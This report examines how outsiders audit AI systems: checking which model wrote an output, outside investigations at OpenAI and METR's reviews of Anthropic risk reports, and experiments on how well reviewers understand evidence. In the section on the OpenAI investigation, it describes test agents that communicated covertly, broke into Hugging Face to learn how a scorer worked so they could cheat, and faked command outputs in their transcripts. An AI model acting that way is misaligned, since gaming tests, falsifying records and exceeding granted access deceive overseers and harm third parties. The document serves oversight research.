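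Thinking Machines Lab wrote code that gives the same result whatever the batch size, but it makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the lab's version and 34.35% on average for LMSYS's own. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the lab's method reduces the server's output by about 20%, presumably in a different test. The same paper proposes that providers record the batch size, the hardware, the software versions and how the work was divided among the chips, so that a reviewer can recreate the same rounding. The hardware matters because the same model, input and seed can give different outputs on different graphics chips, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes.

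A reviewer needs this precision to show that one particular reply came from the stated system, but not for a swap test, where she can run each version hundreds of times and compare the rates.

### Checking which model wrote the reply

The employer's record may name a model that did not produce the recommendation. Many companies run models for others, and they can save money by running a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Software errors can also change the output. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and prevented its software from choosing the most likely tokens.

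They compare several ways to check which model ran:

| Method | What a pass shows | Cost and requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | The stated model and settings produce exactly this text | The model's weights (the numbers that define it), the seed, matching hardware and software, and usually a slower service |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider carried out the stated calculation; the proof does not reveal the weights | For 2,000 tokens from a mid-sized model, about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving |
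| Activation fingerprints | The text fits the stated model's internal calculations, though someone else may have written it | The weights, and a few bytes per token that the provider must save at the time |
| Replay with the same seed | The stated model would have chosen nearly all the same tokens | The weights, the seed and the provider's method of choosing tokens |
| Statistical comparison | The service's answers resemble the stated model's overall | Many answers and a trusted copy of the model; small changes may escape notice |

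Karvonen and colleagues developed a version of the seeded replay that tolerates rounding differences. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider had run the right model. The method could detect heavy compression within 300 tokens, but detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. A slightly wrong configuration often produces more than 95% of the same tokens, so a match on one two-sentence hiring recommendation would prove little. An auditor would have to pool a batch of recommendations from the same period.

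The bigger obstacle is access to the weights. Outsiders can replay a downloadable model, but only the provider, or an auditor it gives access to, can replay a closed one. If a service runs a downloadable model, a customer can spot-check it by sending requests at temperature zero. But a dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Reproducing, explaining and justifying a rejection

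Suppose the provider reruns Baker's application and gets the same rejection, word for word. The reviewer has good evidence that the employer didn't invent or edit the reply, but she has learned nothing new about the reasons, because the second copy leaves out the same things as the first.

A swap test can show that the stated reasons don't fully explain how the model treats people like Baker, but it doesn't show that he deserved an interview. To judge that, someone who knows the job has to compare his résumé with those of the other 200 applicants. He may not have been among the best 20, in which case the mistake was recommending Tamika Williams. A model can also give its real reason when that reason is bad, such as a requirement unrelated to the job.

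Arcuschin and colleagues treat an unmentioned factor as a reason to investigate, not a finding of discrimination. But if the employer has promised that race will play no part, any influence it has matters even if Baker would have been rejected anyway, just as an insurer's promise of a doctor's review matters even when the denial was correct.

### When the provider has retired the model

Providers regularly withdraw old models, so the model that rejected Baker may be gone by the time a complaint arrives. If the provider still has the weights, a court or regulator with the necessary powers could order it to run the old model on the stored prompt with different names, but Baker's adviser could only ask. An employer that used a downloadable model can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy.

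If nobody can run the old model, testing its successor is a poor substitute. Karvonen and Marks saw gaps appear and disappear after changes as small as asking for a reason or adding a line about selectivity, so finding no gap in a new model is weak evidence that the old one had none.

A reviewer can still use the stored decisions to compare interview rates for groups of applicants with similar qualifications, although real applicants differ in more than their names. She can also check the stated reasons against the résumé. If a rejection cites a lack of cloud experience and the résumé lists three years of it, she can show that the reason is wrong without using the model. A person can then reconsider the application, which may get Baker his interview, but the reviewer still couldn't determine whether his name affected the original rejection.

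An employer that learns the model's retirement date in advance could run the swap test before then on a sample of past applications chosen by an outsider, and leave the prompts and replies with that outsider. The results would not settle what happened in Baker's case, but they would preserve evidence about the model that nobody could produce later.

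## Outside investigators at AI companies: what they were allowed to inspect

Baker's adviser could only ask the provider to rerun the model. A few outsiders have had much better access. In 2026, OpenAI let three researchers study its agents' behaviour after a hacking incident. Anthropic has let METR review several of the reports in which the company argues that its models pose very little risk of catastrophe. Both companies took part voluntarily and agreed the terms with the reviewers beforehand.

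### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the report under the same title on Redwood's site. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

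| Subject | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning | A small part of the activity in most transcripts; exact times for nearly all actions |
| Agents' messages | A copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
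| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | Any view of OpenAI's own report before it came out |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters off | The unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents involved |
| OpenAI's systems | Further datasets on request | Direct access |

The original plan was a single two-day visit. For that visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. They were useful for studying how the agents got in, but not for estimating what share of agents stayed out of the attack, because the search was designed to find the ones that took part. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

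The investigators then checked how complete this set was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The method resembles checking a mail gateway's deliveries against an agent's log, except that OpenAI supplied both records.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler fakes. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained administrator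 rights over the system that stored it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident, so it was helping to analyze an incident it had been involved in. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Using a model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would then have had to show its models' raw reasoning to a competitor.

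### What the agreement left out

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six closely resemble questions METR had already proposed for such incidents, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, and impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The question is reasonable, but the answer moves some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

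The agreement excluded several questions that Hugging Face, or a regulator, would probably ask first:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the break-in went
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on the end date, and the transcripts confirm this. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator rights over the software involved that day, but the investigators were not allowed to check this. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI's conference presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training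 since May and went on compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Determining whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack requires the records from May.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day as the investigators' 91 pages. In it, OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's account, and their agreement did not include confirming its claims, so this statement does not mean that they verified it.

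### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses a risk report to argue that a model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that argument, rather than investigating an event. METR did three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). "Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as planting a flaw in its developer's code.

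| Subject of the review | Non-public material METR received | METR's view of the conclusion | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample test data, written answers and staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low | Open issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak | After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
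| Opus 4.6 automating research | An internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report showed it | METR dropped 1 significant and 1 minor issue because it expected a correction |

Anthropic also let METR judge its *redactions*, the passages it removed from the public version. METR asked what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was true, whether the benefit of secrecy outweighed the loss to the public, and whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions in the second report. METR accepted all five, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. It also wanted a more accurate label for another, which Anthropic had removed for "public safety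 reasons" although the removal also protected the company's operational security.

Readers can see where the report was redacted, but they can't tell what information it left out without marking a redaction. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included in the report the information it gave METR only in private messages. The section on automated research has no marked redactions, yet it relies heavily on unpublished evidence.

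METR's main objection to the second report was about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 can tell an artificial scenario from real work, good behaviour in the scenario is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

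Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. Its main evidence was a disputed staff survey, in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the tools around it.

Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. It later learned from Anthropic that one of them, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

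METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explained the problem. The accurate result was that 15 people had given the reassuring answer and one had not answered. The error was a failure of fidelity, and nobody could have detected it from the published report. METR itself had repeated it two months earlier. Even in May, METR had seen only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five people, so it could not fully judge whether they had felt pressure to change their minds.

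The survey's wording was a bigger weakness than the missing answer. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40%, which is not a very low risk, would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%.

METR said that, with only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR therefore accepted the conclusion on its merits but found the record inadequate, the same distinction drawn for the benefit refusal.

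METR dropped some of its other objections for reasons that readers cannot check. It had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained why privately, and METR withdrew the objection without disclosing the cause. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological flaws. The model was probably worse at this than reported, which was reassuring, but METR became slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

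### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only query the system. White-box access lets the auditor inspect its internals, and "outside-the-box" access provides information about how the company built and uses it.

| Access | A question it can answer | Why the levels above it in this table cannot |
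|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Does the model recommend Baker less often under his own name than under another? | |
| Inspecting its internals | Does the part of the model's activations that varies with race cause the gap? | The replies show that the name matters, but not which internal calculation makes it matter |
| Seeing documents and staff | Did anyone at the company know about the gap before release, and what did they do? | Neither the replies nor the weights record what employees knew |

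A reviewer can have the last of these levels without the first. At OpenAI, the investigators could read the main model's raw reasoning and question staff, but they couldn't prompt the model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This makes sense as a security measure, but it ruled out the most obvious experiment, giving the same model a solvable task to see whether it still joined an attack. The investigators had to infer motives from what the agents wrote, but the hiring experiments showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

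METR's lists of what Anthropic shared include documents, data and answers from staff, but not access to the models' weights. METR queried Opus 4.6 in its own tests, as any customer could.

Shortly before the investigation at OpenAI began, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. They would ask what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Tracing motives back to training needs more access than OpenAI gave, since the investigation there excluded training. METR has also tried assessing risk across companies instead of checking one company's argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI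 agents they use internally.

### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which it says is its standard policy. However, it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts.

A reviewer who takes no money from a company may still depend on it for future invitations. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh process might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers therefore know that some sentences might otherwise have been blunter, but can't tell which.

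Both companies also chose most of the material the investigators saw. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was false. Their best protection was that they could ask for more. They received the wider set of transcripts only because they had said the earlier set was incomplete. A company that wanted to hide something could have refused. The investigators could then have reported the gap, but they could not have forced OpenAI to fill it.

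Each company had a say in publication. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They could also publish a statement about whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they stated that it had not, except where the report says otherwise.

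Anthropic had more control on paper. Its agreement with METR for the two 2026 reviews let it redact sensitive information and veto publication. METR reworded one minor point in the March review and nothing in the May one. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. This gave some protection, because people would have noticed if a review never appeared, but they would not have known what METR had found. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

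### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic justified the redactions in its first report by saying the information could help people misuse its models or help its competitors. METR agreed that the removed passages fitted these descriptions. The passages covered topics such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one another. OpenAI limited quotations of raw reasoning, citing intellectual property, and withheld the names of some outside services that the agents had mentioned.

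These are good reasons not to publish something, but weaker reasons not to show it to a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. The EU Court of Justice used a similar solution for trade secrets when it told firms to hand disputed material to an authority or court. However, a court can order disclosure, whereas METR could only recommend it. METR did so once, with some success. Anthropic had removed details of how much more computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. METR considered the information important to its conclusion and asked for a summary. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate, but did not include the figure.

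Privacy was a smaller problem in these reviews than it would be in many others. The OpenAI transcripts came from tests, not from customers' conversations. An investigator who needed to know how a model had treated real patients or job applicants would have to see personal data, or accept records from which the company had removed it. In the second case, the company would control what the investigator could notice.

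Security concerns are harder to answer, because each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak. A reviewer can reduce that risk by working on the company's premises and machines, as the investigators did at OpenAI, but the reviewer then depends on the company for tools as well as evidence.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) welcome these pledges but argue that they leave out what makes supervision work in banking.

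A bank supervisor's pay doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. If the bank ignores her questions, she can issue a warning, then an order, and eventually stop the bank from doing something. An evaluator embedded in an AI company may see as much but can only report it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own reviewers directly. They also want a named supervisor who can halt a few specified actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

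Permanent access would solve one problem the investigators had at OpenAI, because nobody would need to agree in advance which dates mattered. It might not have prevented the attack, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had employees' access, and an evaluator working alongside them might also have missed the traffic's significance, although she would have had less reason to treat it as a nuisance that was holding up the work.

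The first company to accept a supervisor with the power to stop it could fall behind rivals that had not. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that the power should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up. They also admit that a company could withdraw from the contract just when a stop would harm it most, so they expect lasting supervision to need a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the kind of record they recommend.

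Formal powers may also go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August report, describes a small example. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

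### Recording an objection before the decision

METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 reports came too late to affect the model's release. METR sent Anthropic its first draft on 25 February, and by the time it published the review in March, the public had been using the model for weeks. The objections did change the text of the report. METR published its review of the original report alongside an updated review and recommends that readers use the former (METR, 2026), which shows each objection that Anthropic later resolved. For the 2025 report, METR published only the final list of issues and the number of earlier ones, so most of the resolved objections are not public.

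Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company to record objections to a decision before acting on it. For each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. It would also record who decided, whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. If the company writes all this down only after it has acted, the record may prove that somebody listened to the critic, but not that the critic could have changed anything.

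Suppose a tester at an AI company writes on Monday that an important safety test did not run properly and that the company should repeat it before releasing the model. The company releases the model on Thursday. On Friday, a manager adds a line to the file saying "Testing concerns were raised and considered." The line may be true, but a reviewer can't tell whether the manager read the objection before or after the release. A hash of the tester's note, given to an outsider on Monday, would at least prove that the objection was written before the release.

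The date of an objection does not show that it had a chance of changing the decision. By then the company may already have promised the model to its largest customers, and everybody in the meeting may have known that the answer would be no. The record should therefore identify who could still have stopped the release on that day. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies publish how many decisions changed after an objection. If a company records 200 objections and no changes, the objections may all have been bad, but a reviewer would want to read some of them.

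The critic also needs protection. Under this proposal, the supervisor sees who objected, while the public sees only that someone objected and who made the decision. The critic's pay and promotion should not depend on the project going ahead. Without these protections, she might raise her concern only informally, and the file would show a unanimous decision.

Naming the decision-maker also has a drawback, because people who expect blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging the manager on whether she disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, not on how the release turned out. If she had replied to the tester on Monday that a second test covered the same risk, and had attached the result, she could use that record to defend her decision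 even if the model later caused harm.

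## Experiments on whether reviewers understand the evidence

The manager's written reply to the tester helps only if a later reader can work out what it proves. In the housing benefit case, the official signed the refusal 39 seconds after opening the file. A reviewer who understands the log knows that it shows a quick approval from the official's account but doesn't prove that nobody read the payslips. She can also name further evidence that would change her verdict, such as the document storage company's access log.

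It is easier to measure reviewers' confidence, how helpful they find an explanation, or how often they agree with an AI than to test their understanding, but none of these measures shows that they understand the evidence. A reviewer can be confident and wrong, find a clear explanation helpful even though it describes a method the firm never used, or agree with a correct AI without knowing why it is correct.

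### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct an AI that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The applicants they judged were real people. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each then received a loan of 100 points, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who would add well or repay generously. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a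 lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums, and lenders earned more if an applicant they chose had repaid more. 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each of the applicant's characteristics. On a sample screen, a man gets two plus signs for gender and a woman gets two minus signs. The researchers also warned the generic group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

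The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and the generic AI made them less likely to choose Italians. Without an AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that gap, but German participants who used it still favoured Germans. The generic AI pushed choices towards men. The conference paper says that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The centre's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), finds this reversal among male professionals but describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men.

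Participants often overrode the AI, so blind obedience doesn't explain these results. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants picked the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their overrides did not cancel the AI's bias. Lenders with the generic AI also did worse by overriding it. They got back about 110 points on average and would have got 120 by always following it. The real advantage of following it was probably smaller, because the models were trained on the same 528 people they were rating.

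Participants rated the discriminatory AI and the fair one as equally fair, and said they understood both equally well. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people who reported relying on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its advice.

Thirteen volunteers later gave hour-long interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

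The models could do more than add up a separate effect for each characteristic, but the explanations on the screen reduced them to a list of separate weights. Some interviewees thought the AI simply added up these effects, and the researchers acknowledge that the explanations encouraged this mistake.

The experiment measured what people chose, so its results have at least two possible explanations. Lenders may not have noticed that the AI marked women down, or they may have noticed and not minded, since they were paid for repayments, not fairness. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by asking participants which recommendations would change if the AI ignored gender.

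### Overseeing a decision and reviewing it afterwards

The professionals in this experiment were overseers, who take part in a decision while it is still open. A reviewer comes in after the decision is made. She doesn't earn anything from a good loan and isn't bound by the bank's lending targets, but she can't meet the applicant and has to work with whatever records the bank kept. She may also know how the loan turned out, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was at the time.

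As in the example of the three insurance doctors, the reviewer's biggest advantage is that she may see many decisions together. The bias against Italians is visible across the 5,724 choices that people with the generic AI made, though almost any single choice looks defensible. So the experiment doesn't show that a reviewer would have missed the discrimination. It is more relevant to people who approve decisions as they are made, such as the insurers' doctors who signed denials within seconds.

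Reviewers may still share some of the overseers' habits. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research, including work on public officials, in which people relied on an AI selectively, when it supported what they already believed. A reviewer who distrusts an agency could read an ambiguous log as proof of misconduct. Dai and colleagues had volunteers read coding agents' records, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The volunteers usually found the fault in the program but missed most of the falsified records.

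### Longer accounts and more false alarms

Two experiments from 2026 used language models rather than people as readers of finished work. The first, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations. One user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a modest bill. The checking model saw four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and the assistant's choice, which it had to accept or reject. In half of the trials, the choice broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and a review excerpt shown to the model always revealed this. For example, when the chosen restaurant was too expensive, a reviewer complained about an $80 meal for two.

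The researchers varied the *procedural trace*, a written account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. The longest version also included a claim that the assistant had given one requirement an extra check. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement it failed to meet. The table gives the averages for all five models when nothing on the screen indicated which restaurant a review was about.

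| Account shown with the recommendation | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Summary in four steps | 99% | 50% |
| A step for every requirement | 100% | 60% |
| The same, plus a claim of extra checking | 100% | 60% |

These models caught almost every error under all four conditions, even when the account was confident, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. With longer accounts, however, they also rejected far more good recommendations, and overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They were about as good as before at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but their threshold for rejecting one was lower.

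Alibaba's Qwen3 went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points, increases that could be due to chance. Qwen3's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one.

Without labels, the model complained in about 60% of the false alarms that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When Chen and colleagues tagged each review with the restaurant's name, that complaint disappeared, and Qwen3's false alarms with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. Even with the labels, longer accounts produced more false alarms in three of the five models. Often the model rejected a restaurant because it took the lack of a review confirming a requirement as proof that the restaurant didn't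 meet it.

People might react in the opposite way. A language model processes all seven reviews whatever the account claims, but a tired official who reads "I checked the budget" may skip the reviews. Research on automation bias has documented this kind of overtrust in people, but this study had no human participants. The evidence was also always on the screen, so the study doesn't show what happens when the error is hard to find.

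### The same files with and without organisation

The second experiment concerned QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents write and test stock-trading strategies. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three views of the records from each of 44 runs. The first view organised the files by stage of work and linked related ones, the second contained the same files without that organisation, and the third contained only the final files. The model had to find particular pieces of evidence and return their exact location and hash, with the same number of lookups for each view.

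| View of the record | Evidence located | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised and linked | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

To "replay" a decision, the researchers reran the tests on the strategy and tried to reconstruct what the system had authorised and which strategy it had ended with.

The difference between 100% and 43.2% is the useful result, because the files were the same. The zeros are less impressive because Mao and colleagues designed both the record format and the test, and replaying a decision presumably depends on links that the other two views lacked.

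The model could also score 100% by returning the right file every time without knowing whether that file supported the decision. A person reviewing a benefit refusal could probably find three payslips among thirty loose pages without any links, but she would struggle with five thousand. The experiment doesn't show at what point the lack of organisation would start to hinder her.

### What four practitioners wanted from audit records

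Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to make a shopping assistant fail, for instance by getting it to invent a product's specifications. Each person worked once alone and once with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. They often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. This alone doesn't prove that they failed to check the drafts, since a good draft needs little editing, but a reader of the finished report couldn't tell whether they had checked it.

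The researchers then showed the resulting records to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. Besides a summary of the failures, the practitioners wanted to know what the auditors covered, how they produced each finding, and whether someone could repeat a successful attack after the company tried to fix the problem. They also wanted evidence that the auditing agents worked properly.

These requests are close to the definition of understanding given at the start. Suppose an audit lists five false claims about laptops and none about medicines. Without a list of what the auditors tried, a reader can't tell whether the assistant is reliable on medicines or nobody asked about them. If the company claims to have fixed the laptop problem, the reader needs the full conversation behind each failure to test that claim. However, four people are too few to represent a profession, and Park and colleagues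 asked them what they needed, not whether they would interpret it correctly.

### Training, presentation and a first opinion

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training people who oversee AI decisions, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment included neither, so it can't show whether either works. The participants' request for feedback is a reason to try it, since people who never learn how their decisions turned out have little chance to improve.

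*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code. A reviewer who leaves most of the reading to an AI, as the investigators at OpenAI had to, might learn less about the file than one who reads it herself.

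Better presentation has the strongest measured effects of the remedies here, though mostly on language models. Labels and links also take little work to add. In the benefit file, each payslip could carry a note of who supplied it, when, and which line of the decision depends on it. Explanations are less certain to help people. Chen and colleagues cite human studies in which explanations led people to rely on an AI more appropriately, and others in which they increased confidence without improving decisions. If the audited party arranges the file, it also chooses what the reviewer notices first, so she should be able to open the unorganised originals.

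An institution could also ask the reviewer to write down her own verdict before she sees the AI's. The Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't test this, because it asked participants beforehand about their general preferences but not for a first choice on each pair of applicants. Based on research on selective reliance, there is a risk that once she has committed to a verdict, she will accept the AI's answer only if it agrees with hers. Her first verdict would still be worth keeping. If she wrote "can't tell without the payslips" and changed it to "refusal justified" after reading an AI summary, a colleague could ask what new evidence had persuaded her.

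### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers understand a file is to test them on files for which the tester already knows the answer. In an invented example, a regulator prepares 120 benefit refusals. It plants an error in 40 of them, such as an average income that the payslips don't support. Another 60 are sound. It removes the payslips from the remaining 20, so the right answer is "can't tell". Two reviewers read all 120 and must name any error they report.

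| Invented results | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a planted error that the reviewer reported as wrong (of 40) | 36 | 28 |
| Files where the reviewer also named the planted error (of 40) | 20 | 26 |
| Sound files that the reviewer reported as wrong (of 60) | 30 | 6 |
| Files without payslips where the reviewer answered "can't tell" (of 20) | 2 | 13 |

The two basic rates are

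detection rate = planted errors reported / planted errors

false-alarm rate = sound files reported as wrong / sound files

Reviewer A flagged 36 of the 40 wrong files, a detection rate of 90%, and 30 of the 60 correct files, a false-alarm rate of 50%. Reviewer B flagged 28 of the wrong files (70%) and 6 of the correct ones (10%). The regulator would prefer A if it looked only at detection, but someone who reported every file as wrong would have a detection rate of 100%.

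*Signal detection theory*, which Chen and colleagues used for their language models, combines the two rates into a measure of how well a reader tells bad files from good ones:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A's sensitivity is about 1.3 and B's is about 1.8. B is better at telling the files apart, while A is more inclined to report an error. The other rows of the table support this, since B named the planted error more often and usually recognised when the evidence was missing.

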